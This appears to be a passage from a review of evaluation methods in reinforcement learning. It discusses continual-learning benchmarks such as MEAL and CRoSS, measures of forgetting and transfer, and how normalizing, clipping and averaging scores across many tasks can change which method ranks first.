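Counting only online steps also leaves out the experience used to produce demonstrations. The agents that made MMBench's recordings took more than a billion environment steps in total, over ten times as many as Newt is allotted online. Publishing the recordings is worthwhile because later users can download them instead of running those steps again. But a method that needs demonstrations cannot start on a task that no existing agent or person can do.

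The source of the recordings may matter too. MMBench's experts use TD-MPC2, the method Newt is based on, so Newt might imitate them more easily than an unrelated agent would. Hansen and colleagues did not test this. Comparing recordings from people or from several kinds of agent would show whether the choice of expert affects the ranking.

LIBERO tests agents from a fixed set of starting positions, so an agent could do well by memorizing a few motions. Zhang and colleagues instead draw new object positions for every test episode, within the range that the 50 demonstrations cover. An agent then has to adjust its movements, though objects never start far from where they were in the demonstrations.

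Hansen and colleagues describe no use of demonstrations by PPO or FastTD3, the online competitors in their main comparison, so Newt's advantage over them reflects both a different learning method and extra information. The fairer comparison is with the version of Newt trained without demonstrations, which appears in the same plot. Testing a new method on MMBench with and without the supplied demonstrations, using the same number of online steps, would separate the two effects.

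## Testing agents on long sequences of tasks

Researchers can now check whether results from short sequences also hold for longer ones, because fast simulators have made sequences of 100 tasks practical, at least for simple games. A method that works well over ten tasks can fail over a hundred, so which method looks best can depend on the length of the sequence.

### Choices in the protocol

In MEAL, for example, Tomilin and colleagues train two agents as cooks in each kitchen for 100 million steps, or 122 rounds of learning. When training in a kitchen ends, the agents keep their weights, discard their latest batch of experience and move to the next kitchen. Each test runs ten episodes in every kitchen of the sequence, and the researchers repeat the whole experiment with five seeds.

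A designer also has to decide what the agent knows about the current task. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, distinguish a task's identity, which can guide the choice of behavior, from a task boundary, the signal that a new task has begun, which the learning method can use to decide when to store what it has learned. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the most common methods for reducing forgetting, needs boundaries because it measures which weights a task relied on when that task ends.

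Suites differ a good deal on both points. *CRoSS* (Denker and Gepperth, 2026), the newest in the table below, has long sequences for a small wheeled robot and short ones for a robot arm.

| Suite | Longest sequence | What the agent receives | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual World | 20 tasks | Task label, with separate outputs for each task | All tasks, every 20,000 steps |
| MEAL | 100 tasks | Task label, with separate outputs for each task | All tasks, at regular intervals |
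| Continual Bench | 6 tasks | Current reward function; boundaries only for methods that need them | All tasks, throughout training |
| CRoSS | 150 tasks | Sensor readings | First task only, at a few points |

Even in CRoSS, the training program uses the boundaries between tasks to make the agent explore more at the start of each task and less as the task goes on.

### The three standard scores

Suppose an agent learns tasks A, B and C in that order, and a researcher tests it after each one. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 1.

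| Tested after | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.80 | | |
| Task B | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| Task C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Average final performance is the mean of the last row. With N tasks, and sᵢ(T) for the score on task i at the end of the sequence,

S = (1/N) · Σᵢ sᵢ(T) = (0.40 + 0.60 + 0.50) ÷ 3 = 0.50

The simplest measure of forgetting is the agent's score on task i just after training on it, at time τᵢ, minus its final score on that task. The measure excludes the last task because the agent has had no time to forget it.

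F = (1/(N − 1)) · Σᵢ (sᵢ(τᵢ) − sᵢ(T)) = (0.40 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.30

This formula ignores task A's drop to 0.20 before its partial recovery, but MEAL's version includes it. For every test after τᵢ, Tomilin and colleagues calculate the fraction of the original score that the agent has lost, counting any gain as zero. They then take a weighted average with weights e^(−a·u), where u rises from 0 at the end of the task's own training to 1 at the end of the sequence, so earlier losses count more. With a = 1, task A's losses of 75 and 50 percent have weights of 0.61 and 0.37, which gives 0.66. Task B lost 25 percent, so the average over the two tasks is 0.45, compared with 0.30 under the first formula.

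Forward transfer compares how fast an agent learns a task with how fast a fresh agent learns it. AUCᵢ is the agent's average score on task i while it trains on that task, and AUCᵢᵇ is the same quantity for a baseline agent that trains only on task i.

FTᵢ = (AUCᵢ − AUCᵢᵇ) ÷ (1 − AUCᵢᵇ)

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the sequence | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Single-task baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
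| Forward transfer | 0 | 0.20 | −0.50 |

The average is −0.10. Some authors leave out the first task, which has no predecessors, and would report −0.15. Either way, a 100-task sequence needs 100 baseline runs.

The denominator is the room left for improvement, so a small gap on an easy task can dominate the average. If the baseline scores 0.9 and the agent 0.8, the transfer is −1. The formula also works only if scores stay below 1. In MEAL they can go higher, because 1 is the pace of one perfect cook and two cooks can work faster. If the baseline averaged 1.2 and the agent 1.4, the formula would give −1 even though the agent learned faster. MEAL's published definition has no safeguard against this. MEAL also reports forward transfer of −0.58 for EWC on easy kitchens in its main comparison and +0.20 in a comparison of reward settings, without explaining the difference. I would trust its average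 scores more than its transfer scores.

In Continual Bench, Liu and colleagues avoid the extra training that baseline runs require by measuring regret, the average gap between the agent's success rate on the current task and 100 percent. In the invented example, regret is 1 minus the mean of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, or 0.50. High regret can mean either that the agent learns slowly or that the task is hard.

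None of these scores is enough on its own. The table shows MEAL's results for several methods on easy kitchens, apparently in a 20-task sequence.

| Method | Average final score | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.32 |
| AGEM, which stores old experience and removes conflicts from new updates | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| EWC | 1.00 | 0.02 | −0.58 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 0.00 | −0.21 |
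| PackNet, which freezes part of the network after each task | 1.75 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

EWC forgot almost nothing but finished well behind PackNet because it had learned less. The same trade-off appears in Continual Bench. With SAC as the underlying learner, EWC had a final average success of 31.5 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for fine-tuning, but its regret was higher, at 77.4 percent compared with 67.7 percent.

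Agents' behavior can also change while their score stays steady. Tomilin and colleagues measured how differently the two cooks act, as a sign of how they divide the work, and used that measure instead of the soup score in the forgetting formula. For EWC on easy kitchens, forgetting was 0.01 for the soup score and 0.58 for the division of work.

### What changes between 10 and 100 tasks

MEAL's most important experiment compares EWC with Online EWC on easy kitchens, with everything but the length of the sequence held constant. EWC adds a penalty to the training loss:

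loss = task loss + (λ/2) · Σₜ Σᵢ Fₜ,ᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ₜ,ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is a network weight, θ*ₜ,ᵢ is its value at the end of task t, and Fₜ,ᵢ estimates how much task t depends on that weight. Each term acts like a spring that pulls the weight back toward θ*ₜ,ᵢ, and λ scales the strength of all the springs. Every finished task adds another set of terms.

Online EWC keeps one set of penalties, which pull the weights toward their most recent values. After each task, it multiplies the old importance values by 0.9 and adds the new ones. If a weight matters equally to every task, its total penalty strength under Online EWC never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 times that of a single task, while under EWC it grows without limit.

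| Tasks | EWC score | Online EWC score | EWC stiffness during the last task | Online EWC stiffness during the last task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 9 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 19 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 1.45 | 99 | 10.0 |

The stiffness columns follow from the formulas, and the 20-task scores come from the main comparison. The two methods score almost the same with ten tasks, but with 100 tasks Online EWC scores six times as high as the other method.

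EWC's scores are consistent with an agent that learns about a dozen kitchens and then stops learning new ones. If it reached 1.6 in each kitchen it learned and 0 in the rest, a score of 1.00 over 20 tasks would mean it had learned 12 or 13 kitchens, and 0.23 over 100 tasks would mean about 14. On medium kitchens, Tomilin and colleagues found that EWC's average score stopped rising after about 20 tasks, while Online EWC's kept rising.

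The result does not show that EWC must fail on long sequences. The settings list gives one value of λ, 10¹¹, for all the experiments. A smaller value would leave the network freer to change late in the sequence, but would protect the first few tasks less. When EWC fails also depends on the underlying algorithm. In the easy kitchens of the main comparison, its score rose from 1.00 to 1.47 when the cooks trained with HAPPO, which updates them one at a time, instead of independent PPO. The 100-task comparison covers only two of the eight methods. PackNet won the 20-task comparison, but it divides a fixed-size network among the tasks, so its lead there is weak evidence about 100 tasks.

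### Outputs and storage that grow with the sequence

All the methods in MEAL's main comparison give each kitchen its own head on top of shared layers. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced these with one shared head, the scores of EWC, MAS and ER-ACE (a method that replays old experience) fell to about a third. Removing the one-hot task label made almost no difference, probably because the choice of head already identifies the task.

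Separate heads seem to help only when the training method also protects the shared layers. In another experiment, one learning agent cooked with eight different partners in turn. Separate heads improved Online EWC and Online MAS, most clearly in the harder kitchens, but did not help plain fine-tuning, which still overwrites the shared layers.

Each head connects 128 units to six actions and one value estimate, so it needs about 900 weights. The shared layers for the easy kitchens have about 180,000 weights, and 100 heads add about 90,000 more. That is manageable, but with a thousand kitchens the heads would have five times as many weights as the shared layers. An agent with a head for every task also can't act until someone tells it which task it is doing.

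Other methods are limited by how much past experience they can store. In MEAL, AGEM's memory holds 100,000 steps. If the tasks share it equally, each gets 10,000 steps in a ten-task sequence and 1,000 in a 100-task one. Liu and colleagues saw a similar memory-based method get worse as old experience became a smaller part of what it stored. Meinert and colleagues point out that an agent can look stable just by keeping all its past experience or a separate model for each task, so they want evaluations to declare limits on storage, model size and computation. A report on a long sequence should at least give the network and memory sizes at the start and end.

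### Networks that stop learning without a penalty

EWC's penalty limits changes to a network's weights, but a network can also lose its ability to learn without such a penalty, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Tomilin and colleagues tested for it by fine-tuning agents on the same ten easy kitchens once, three times and ten times in a row. Repeating the kitchens keeps their difficulty constant, so any slowdown in learning must come from the agent.

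| Times through the ten kitchens | Loss in average score while learning | Inactive units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 41% |
| 3 | 17% | 43% |
| 10 | 20% | 51% |

A unit counts as inactive if its average output is at most 1 percent of the layer's mean. Most of the slowdown came in the first few repetitions, while the share of inactive units rose more gradually. Performance hardly changed in two kitchens, but in four others the agents never regained their first-round scores.

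The ten repetitions total 10 billion steps, and Tomilin and colleagues consider the loss notably smaller than in earlier studies. They suspect the separate heads are the reason, but did not run this test without them. The agents had also seen every kitchen before, which should have helped them, so the measured loss may understate how much slower they would be in a new kitchen.

### The order of the tasks

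Ten tasks can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, but a benchmark usually uses only one. Liu and colleagues ordered the tasks in Continual Bench so that each takes place as far as possible from the one before, which makes the change between tasks larger. An order with smaller changes might have given different results.

MEAL compares agents trained on five easy, five medium and five hard kitchens, in that order, with agents trained only on kitchens of a single difficulty. On the hard kitchens, tasks 11 to 15, the first group averaged 0.65 and the second 0.33. The two groups did not clearly differ on the medium kitchens. With five seeds, the confidence intervals for the hard kitchens overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a twofold difference is as large as many of the gaps between methods.

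Drawing tasks at random, as MEAL does within a difficulty level, at least prevents the designer from accidentally favoring a method. A suite with a fixed list of tasks can shuffle it for each run and use the same set of orders for every method. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for language-model agents, averaging five runs of each system, potentially with the problems in a different order each time. It also compares each system with a copy that has no memory of earlier problems, which serves the same purpose as the single-task baseline in forward transfer.

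### What a sparse test schedule misses

Because the cost of testing every task grows with the square of the sequence length, designers of long sequences test less. Denker and Gepperth go furthest. In one of their benchmarks, the wheeled robot follows colored lines through 150 tasks of 9,000 steps each and has to light the correct lamp on the way. They report only the reward on the first task, at six points in the sequence:

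| Tested after task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 70 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per step on task 1 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.05 | −0.21 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

The agent, a standard one with no protection against forgetting, lost the skill between tasks 10 and 70. The table doesn't show exactly when, or whether task 1 is typical. Consecutive tasks in this benchmark share three of their four tracks, so the agent kept practicing parts of task 1 for a while after training on it ended.

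Testing every earlier task after each new one would take about 3.4 million steps, compared with 1.35 million for training. Testing only ten tasks, spread across the sequence, after each new task would take at most 450,000 steps and would show whether performance on early and late tasks declines at different rates.

Denker and Gepperth do run the full set of tests on a shorter sequence of ten tasks, in which the arm must reach different points. On the third task, the agent's reward was 0.53 just after training and 0.69 three tasks later. It then fell to −1.18, stayed negative for two more tasks, and was back at 0.64 at the end. A researcher who tested only just after training on each task and at the end of the sequence would have recorded a small improvement.

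Performance can also drop within a single task. Meinert and colleagues describe a "stability gap," in which performance on old tasks falls sharply at a transition and later recovers. Only tests during the new task's training can detect it. MEAL's paper is unclear about how often agents were tested, giving an interval of 100 rounds of learning in the text and five in the settings list. With 122 rounds per task, agents would be tested about once per kitchen at the first interval and about 24 times at the second.

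### One consistent world

Liu and colleagues require all tasks in Continual Bench to obey the same physics, a condition that Continual World does not meet. They give the example of a door and a drawer whose handles occupy the same places in the observation. When the gripper pulls, the door handle swings in an arc, while the drawer handle moves in a straight line. They argue that such conflicts make it hard to study forgetting or transfer. The conflict does not show up in Continual World's own experiments, where agents have task labels and a separate head for each task.

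The ten Continual World tasks that Denker and Gepperth list include a faucet, which turns, and a window, which slides, so the objection probably still applies even though the list has no door or drawer.

Continual Bench places six tasks in one scene, in a circle around a robot arm. Liu and colleagues used it to test an agent that learns a single model of the world and plans with it. Each update finds the best fit to all the data so far without storing that data. The agent finished with an average success rate of 72.9 percent over the six tasks, practically the same as the 73.1 percent for an agent that kept all its experience and retrained on it. A similar planning agent trained by fine-tuning reached 24.9 percent.

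This suite suits that method very well because the physics never change and the agent receives each task's reward function, so it only has to learn how the world works. The design may also be hard to extend, since every new task needs its own space in the scene.

Denker and Gepperth criticize Continual World for different reasons. They say its tasks hardly require learning, because a standard calculation of joint angles could move the arm to its target. This is fair for reaching a point, but pulling a stick or unplugging a peg also involves contact with objects. They also claim, wrongly, that Continual World has no real physics engine. Its tasks come from Meta-World, which runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo.

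### Tuning over the agent's whole lifetime

Researchers usually choose hyperparameters by running each candidate setting for the full length of the experiment and reporting the best one. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024) argue in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* that this defeats the purpose of continual learning. Someone who installs an agent to run a water treatment plant can't first run it there for years with 50 different learning rates. The paper proposes that if an agent will run for n steps, its designer may tune it on only the first k percent of them, and must then fix the settings and run the full n steps.

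In one test, an agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects for 10 million steps, and the program swaps two entries of its observation every 10,000 steps. At k = 1, the designer tunes on 1 percent of the run and sees only 10 of the roughly 1,000 swaps. DQN, a standard algorithm for learning the value of each action, did well during this period, but its performance collapsed afterwards. Tuning on 1 percent had selected a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate selected by tuning on the whole run. Something similar happened with SAC on a four-legged robot that had to walk for the first half of the experiment and run for the second. The tuned settings helped it learn to walk, but it learned almost nothing about running.

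Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that when designers could tune algorithms over an agent's whole lifetime, all the algorithms did equally well, so the comparison could not show which were suited to continual learning. When tuning was limited, recent continual-learning algorithms beat the standard ones.

MEAL's EWC result shows how the choice of tuning tasks could affect conclusions about a long sequence. A designer who tuned on the first ten kitchens would have found EWC and Online EWC about equally good, and would have learned only later that EWC fails. Tuning on all 100 might have led to a weaker penalty that made EWC look acceptable and hid this weakness.

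Under this proposal, a short tuning period favors settings that learn fast at the start, and a method may fail because the designer saw too little to tune it well rather than because it is bad at continual learning. Mesbahi and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of tuning needed depends on both the agent and the environment, and in their tests performance improved as k grew. Results at one value of k are therefore hard to interpret, and a curve over several values would be more informative.

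Many developers have a simulator and could rehearse a whole deployment in it, but this works only if the simulator includes the changes the agent will meet. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, identify four sources of change after deployment and argue that the best deployed agents never stop adapting. If they are right, rehearsal can't replace the ability to cope with unfamiliar changes.

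When a suite generates its tasks, a researcher can compromise by tuning on kitchens from one set of seeds and testing on kitchens from another. The tuning sequences also have to be shorter than the test sequence, so that the researcher doesn't tune to the test length.

### The case against predefined sequences

Some researchers think the whole format is wrong. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that the field still relies on ideas from traditional reinforcement learning, in which learning ends once the agent finds an optimal policy.

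Meinert and colleagues make the most detailed case, listing ten properties that a continual agent should have. The first concerns the test itself, in which the agent should receive no task labels or boundaries and should learn throughout one uninterrupted life. They object to resets because these can hide the consequences of the agent's actions by refilling a resource it has used up or rescuing it from a bad position. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten properties, and outline a small persistent world as a possible benchmark.

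MEAL meets only the part of that first requirement about learning throughout. Its kitchens reset after each episode, and the methods use both task labels and task boundaries. But the standard scores also depend on separate tasks with known boundaries. Measuring forgetting requires knowing when training on a task ended, and measuring forward transfer requires a matching agent that learned the task alone. Without separate tasks, researchers would have to measure particular abilities instead, as Meinert and colleagues propose. It would also be harder to find out why an agent failed, since the designers would no longer control what it encountered and when. Meinert and colleagues accept that individual abilities can be studied in simpler settings, and object mainly to treating success there as evidence of lifelong learning.

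### Sequence lengths in late 2026

Current work still mostly uses short sequences. *Compatibility-Conditioned Policy Preservation for Continual Vision-Language-Action Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) tests a method for robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into actions. Two of its three simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Long, have ten tasks each. The third, LIBERO-30*, is longer, and the test on a physical arm has five tasks. These models learn by imitating demonstrations, not by trial and error, so the computation needed for simulated practice can't explain the short sequences.

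They use "forward transfer" to mean how well a model learns each new task, with no single-task baseline, so their 87.8 percent on LIBERO-Goal can't be compared with MEAL's forward transfer of −0.05 for PackNet. LwF, an older method, had the lowest forgetting on LIBERO-Goal at −46.9, meaning that its scores rose after training on each task had ended. Its forward transfer was only 9.1, so it had initially learned very little that it could forget.

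Even Tomilin and colleagues use 20 tasks for most of their experiments. Their main comparison covers eight methods, three difficulty levels and five seeds, for a total of 120 runs. At two minutes per task, 120 runs of 20 tasks take about 80 GPU-hours, excluding testing. With 100 tasks per run, the same comparison would take 480 GPU-hours, based on their reported four hours per run.

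## Turning hundreds of scores into one comparison

One run on MMBench produces 200 task scores, and a comparison of three methods with five runs each produces 3,000. Papers usually reduce these to one number per method. How researchers measure each task, rescale the scores and average them can change which method ranks first. A standard way of calculating the margin of error also gives wrong results when one agent learns all the tasks together.

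### Scoring one task

Tasks with a clear goal are usually scored by success rate. Researchers can count an episode as a success if the goal is met at any moment, or only if it still holds at the last step. A robot that pushes a puck across its target and off the other side succeeds only under the looser rule. Hansen and colleagues use the stricter rule for Meta-World and ManiSkill3. Results under the two rules are not comparable, because the looser rule always gives an equal or higher score.

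Many tasks have no clear goal, so their score is the return. This is true of at least 79 of MMBench's 200 tasks, including all the DMControl, Box2D and Atari tasks. At least 66 use the success rate, and the other 55, from ManiSkill3 and MiniArcade, include both kinds. A score of 0.5 therefore means half the episodes solved in one task and half the maximum reward in another. A walker that earns nothing while it spends 100 of its 500 steps getting up can't score above 0.8, even if it then walks perfectly.

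The number of test episodes limits how precisely anyone can know a success rate. If the true rate is p and there are n independent episodes, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

√( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

If an agent's true success rate on a task is 0.5, the standard error of its measured success rate is 0.16 with ten episodes and 0.07 with 50. McLean and colleagues test each Meta-World task with 50 episodes, one for each goal position. An average over many tasks needs fewer episodes per task, because the errors in different tasks mostly cancel out. With ten episodes on each of 200 tasks, the standard error of the average is about 0.01. Claims about individual tasks need more episodes and more caution. If two identical methods are compared with a separate significance test on each of 200 tasks, at the usual 5 percent threshold, about ten tasks will show a significant difference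 by chance.

Researchers must also decide which version of the agent to test, since scores go up and down during training. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (November 2026) introduces EZ-IGP, an agent that plans by searching among a fixed set of candidates. For each run on each task, the paper reports the highest test score reached at any point in training.

Reporting an agent's best test score biases results upward. Suppose an agent's true score stays at 0.50 and each test has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of ten tests will average about 0.58, and the best of 100 about 0.63. The bias is larger for methods whose scores fluctuate more and for those tested more often. A multi-task agent's best score on walking may also come from an early version of the network and its best on sitting from a late one, in which case no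 single network achieved the reported average.

EZ-IGP's peak scores average 0.787 after normalization on the 14 tasks it learned from HumanoidBench, a suite for a simulated humanoid with hands. A separate comparison of design choices gives 0.743 for the same settings, tested near the end of training. The paper doesn't explain the 0.044 gap, but choosing peaks would produce one in this direction. The paper also plots full learning curves, which show how well each method held on to its gains.

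Martinez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models*, avoid the problem by averaging the returns from the last 200 updates of every run instead of choosing a checkpoint. Judging from their settings, this window covers about the last sixth of training on two of their tasks and the last twelfth on the third. The average reduces noise but slightly understates the performance of an agent that is still improving. Someone who wants to use the best checkpoint can choose it with one set of test episodes and then score it on a fresh set, as long as the same checkpoint is used for all the tasks.

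### Putting scores on one scale

Returns from different tasks need a common scale before anyone averages them. On HumanoidBench, the threshold for success is 12,000 in the reaching task and between 700 and 1,200 in the other 13 tasks. EZ-IGP beats EZ-M, the older agent it is built on, by 0.787 to 0.754 on the normalized average. On the plain average of returns, EZ-M wins by 962 to 941, because reaching makes up about two-fifths of the total and EZ-M is better at it.

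The usual formula uses two reference points for each task:

normalized score = (R − R_random) ÷ (R_expert − R_random)

An agent's normalized score is (R − R_random) ÷ (R_expert − R_random), where R is its return, R_random is the return of a policy that acts at random, and R_expert is that of a strong agent. A score of 0 matches the random policy and 1 matches the expert. In Spread, a game used by Martinez and colleagues in which three agents must cover three landmarks, the random policy has a return of −79.14 and the expert −28.46. A return of −40 therefore gives a score of (−40 + 79.14) ÷ (−28.46 + 79.14) = 0.77.

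Subtracting the random score matters most in tasks that give a lot of reward for doing very little. In HumanoidBench's crawling task, a random policy earns 279 and the success threshold is 800. EZ-IGP's return of 648 is 81 percent of the threshold, but only 71 percent of the way from the random score to the threshold.

The upper reference can be a trained agent, a person, a success threshold or a theoretical maximum, and a score of 1 means something different in each case. Hansen and colleagues divide DMControl returns by 1,000, the highest possible return, whether or not an agent can reach it. After 5 million steps per task, the single-task agents averaged 0.51 in Atari and 0.92 in ManiSkill3. Relative to those agents, Newt's 0.13 in Atari is about 25 percent and its 0.69 in ManiSkill3 about 75 percent. Researchers who use a trained agent as the reference should publish its return, since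 a weaker reference makes every later method look better.

*Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Narendra, Maribjonov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1, then multiplies by 1,000. This clipping gives every task the same range and keeps a few very high scores from dominating the average. It also gives an agent that beats the expert the same score as one that matches it, and an agent that does worse than chance the same score as one at chance level.

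Martinez and colleagues don't clip their scores, which are scaled so that the expert gets 100. In the game Adversary, seven of their nine methods averaged above 100, from 100.34 to 105.81. Clipping would have made these seven look almost identical. On HumanoidBench, clipping each task's average at 1 lowers the score of EZ-IGP from 0.787 to 0.694 and of Nauman and colleagues' BRC from 0.576 to 0.537. The gap shrinks from 0.21 to 0.16 because EZ-IGP averages above 1 on six tasks and BRC on three.

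Clipping individual runs also distorts scores near the limits. An agent as good as chance will score below 0 in about half its runs. Clipping raises those runs to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so the agent's average becomes positive, about 0.02 if the runs have a standard deviation of 0.05. Researchers who want clipped scores can publish the unclipped ones too.

### Averages and what they leave out

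The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. Every task affects it, but one extreme score can change it a lot. The median is the middle score, so extreme values hardly affect it, but it does not depend on the exact size of most other scores either.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean as a compromise between the mean and the median. It pools the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. They found that it needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision.

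The table shows the three measures for the published HumanoidBench results. Only the average for each task is available, so the interquartile mean here drops the three lowest and three highest of the 14 task averages.

| Method | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-IGP | 0.787 | 0.686 | 0.796 |
| EZ-M | 0.754 | 0.707 | 0.784 |
| BRC | 0.576 | 0.418 | 0.521 |

EZ-IGP leads on the mean and the interquartile mean, but EZ-M leads on the median. With 14 tasks, the median is the average of the seventh and eighth scores. For both agents these are the hurdle and crawling tasks, where EZ-M is slightly better. Scores on the other 12 tasks could change a lot without affecting the median.

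The interquartile mean leaves out the three hardest tasks for both agents, two balancing tasks and a maze. It therefore excludes one of the largest improvements in the comparison, from 0.12 for EZ-M to 0.38 for EZ-IGP on the easier of the two balancing tasks.

The problem can be much worse. Suppose an agent learns ten tasks in each of ten runs, always solving eight of them and never the other two, so that its 100 scores are 80 ones and 20 zeros. The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of the scores, which contains all 20 zeros, and comes out at 1. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task gets only 0.9, even though its mean is 0.9 and the first agent's is 0.8. Discarding extreme scores makes sense when they come from unlucky runs, but in a multi-task suite they often come from hard tasks, and learning those may be the point of the research. Averaging the tasks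 within each run, then taking the interquartile mean of the run averages, removes unusual runs without removing any tasks.

A performance profile avoids choosing a single average. For every threshold τ, it shows the share of scores above τ:

P(τ) = (number of run and task scores above τ) ÷ (number of runs × number of tasks)

Three points on the HumanoidBench profiles, again using task averages, are:

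| Method | Above 0.25 | Above 0.45 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-IGP | 93% | 71% | 43% |
| EZ-M | 86% | 79% | 36% |
| BRC | 71% | 50% | 21% |

EZ-IGP has fewer near-failures than EZ-M and more tasks above the success threshold, but EZ-M does better in between. A single average would hide the fact that their profiles cross. EZ-M's profile is never below BRC's, a pattern that *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) calls stochastic dominance. A method that dominates another in this way has a mean, median and interquartile mean at least as high as the other's, so the choice among them can't reverse the ranking.

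The same paper uses rank distributions, which show how often each method comes first, second and so on across the tasks. Ranks don't depend on the scale of the scores, but a win by 0.001 counts the same as a win by 0.5.

### One agent against 200 in MMBench

Hansen and colleagues' comparison of Newt with the 200 single-task agents shows how the choice of average and training budget affects a result. The columns give scores after 20 million and 100 million steps across all tasks, and after a billion for the single-task agents only. The domains are ordered by the gap after 100 million steps, from smallest to largest.

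| Domain | Tasks | Newt, 20M | Separate, 20M | Newt, 100M | Separate, 100M | Separate, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill3 | 36 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Atari | 27 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| DMControl | 21 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Meta-World | 49 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| DMControl Extended | 16 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| RoboDesk | 6 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
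| MiniArcade | 19 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| OGBench | 12 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MuJoCo | 6 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Box2D | 8 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Average over tasks, as published | 200 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Average over domains | 10 domains | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Newt's published task average at 20 million steps, 0.31, looks wrong. Weighting its domain scores by the number of tasks gives 0.34, and rounding can't account for the difference. The other published task averages match their domain scores, weighted the same way, to within about 0.01. If Newt's domain scores are correct, the published average understates how close it was to the separate agents early in training.

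After 100 million steps, Newt trails by 0.21 when every task counts equally and by 0.27 when every domain does. Meta-World and ManiSkill3 have 85 of the 200 tasks, so they carry 42.5 percent of the weight in the first average and 20 percent in the second. Newt does relatively well in those two domains, and its largest deficits are in Box2D and MuJoCo, which have 14 tasks between them. Averaging over tasks favors agents that do well in the domain with the most tasks, including 17 versions of picking something up. Averaging over domains gives a RoboDesk task eight times the weight of a Meta-World task. Neither weighting is neutral, so a paper can report both averages.

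The result also depends on when training stops. At 20 million steps, Newt outscores the separate agents in DMControl, DMControl Extended, ManiSkill3 and Atari, which contain 100 of the 200 tasks. Its leads in DMControl (0.17) and ManiSkill3 (0.16) are large, but those in DMControl Extended (0.02) and Atari (0.01) are too small to mean much. By 100 million steps, Newt no longer leads in any domain. In DMControl, its score rises by only 0.01 while the separate agents' score more than doubles.

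Newt probably led early partly because it had demonstrations, which the separate agents didn't. Sharing one network across related tasks may also help at the beginning and hold the agent back later. The table isn't enough to separate these explanations, but it shows why a single budget is a poor basis for saying that multi-task training saves experience. A comparison that stopped at 20 million steps and covered only DMControl and ManiSkill3 would have reached the opposite conclusion from the full one.

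### Luck that a whole run shares

Hansen and colleagues' table has no margins of error, and calculating them takes some care. The 200 scores from a run of Newt all come from one network, which started from one set of random weights and learned from one stream of experience. A good start can raise many of the scores together, and a bad stretch of training can lower them together. Each score also varies for reasons of its own. A simple model of the score is

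score of task k in run j = average for task k + luck of run j + remaining variation

If the luck of a run has standard deviation σ_run and the remaining variation has standard deviation σ_task, the average over K tasks and N runs has a standard error of

√( σ_run² ÷ N + σ_task² ÷ (N × K) )

Suppose σ_run is 0.02, σ_task is 0.15 and there are five runs. The table compares this formula with a calculation that treats all the scores as independent.

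| Tasks | Correct standard error | Treating all scores as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

With ten tasks, the mistake hardly matters, because the variation in individual tasks is much larger than the luck shared across a run. With 200 tasks, the individual variation has mostly averaged out but the shared luck remains, so a calculation that assumes independence gives about half the true standard error. Adding tasks cannot bring the standard error below 0.02 ÷ √5, or about 0.009, while adding runs reduces it steadily. The number of runs therefore matters more in a larger suite.

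These values of σ_run and σ_task are only illustrative, but the HumanoidBench results also suggest that tasks in the same run share luck. If EZ-IGP's scores on the 14 tasks varied independently, the spreads reported for each task would imply a standard deviation of about 0.019 for a run's average score. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* reports 0.041, about twice as much. This evidence is weak, because there were only three runs and the two figures may come from different points in training.

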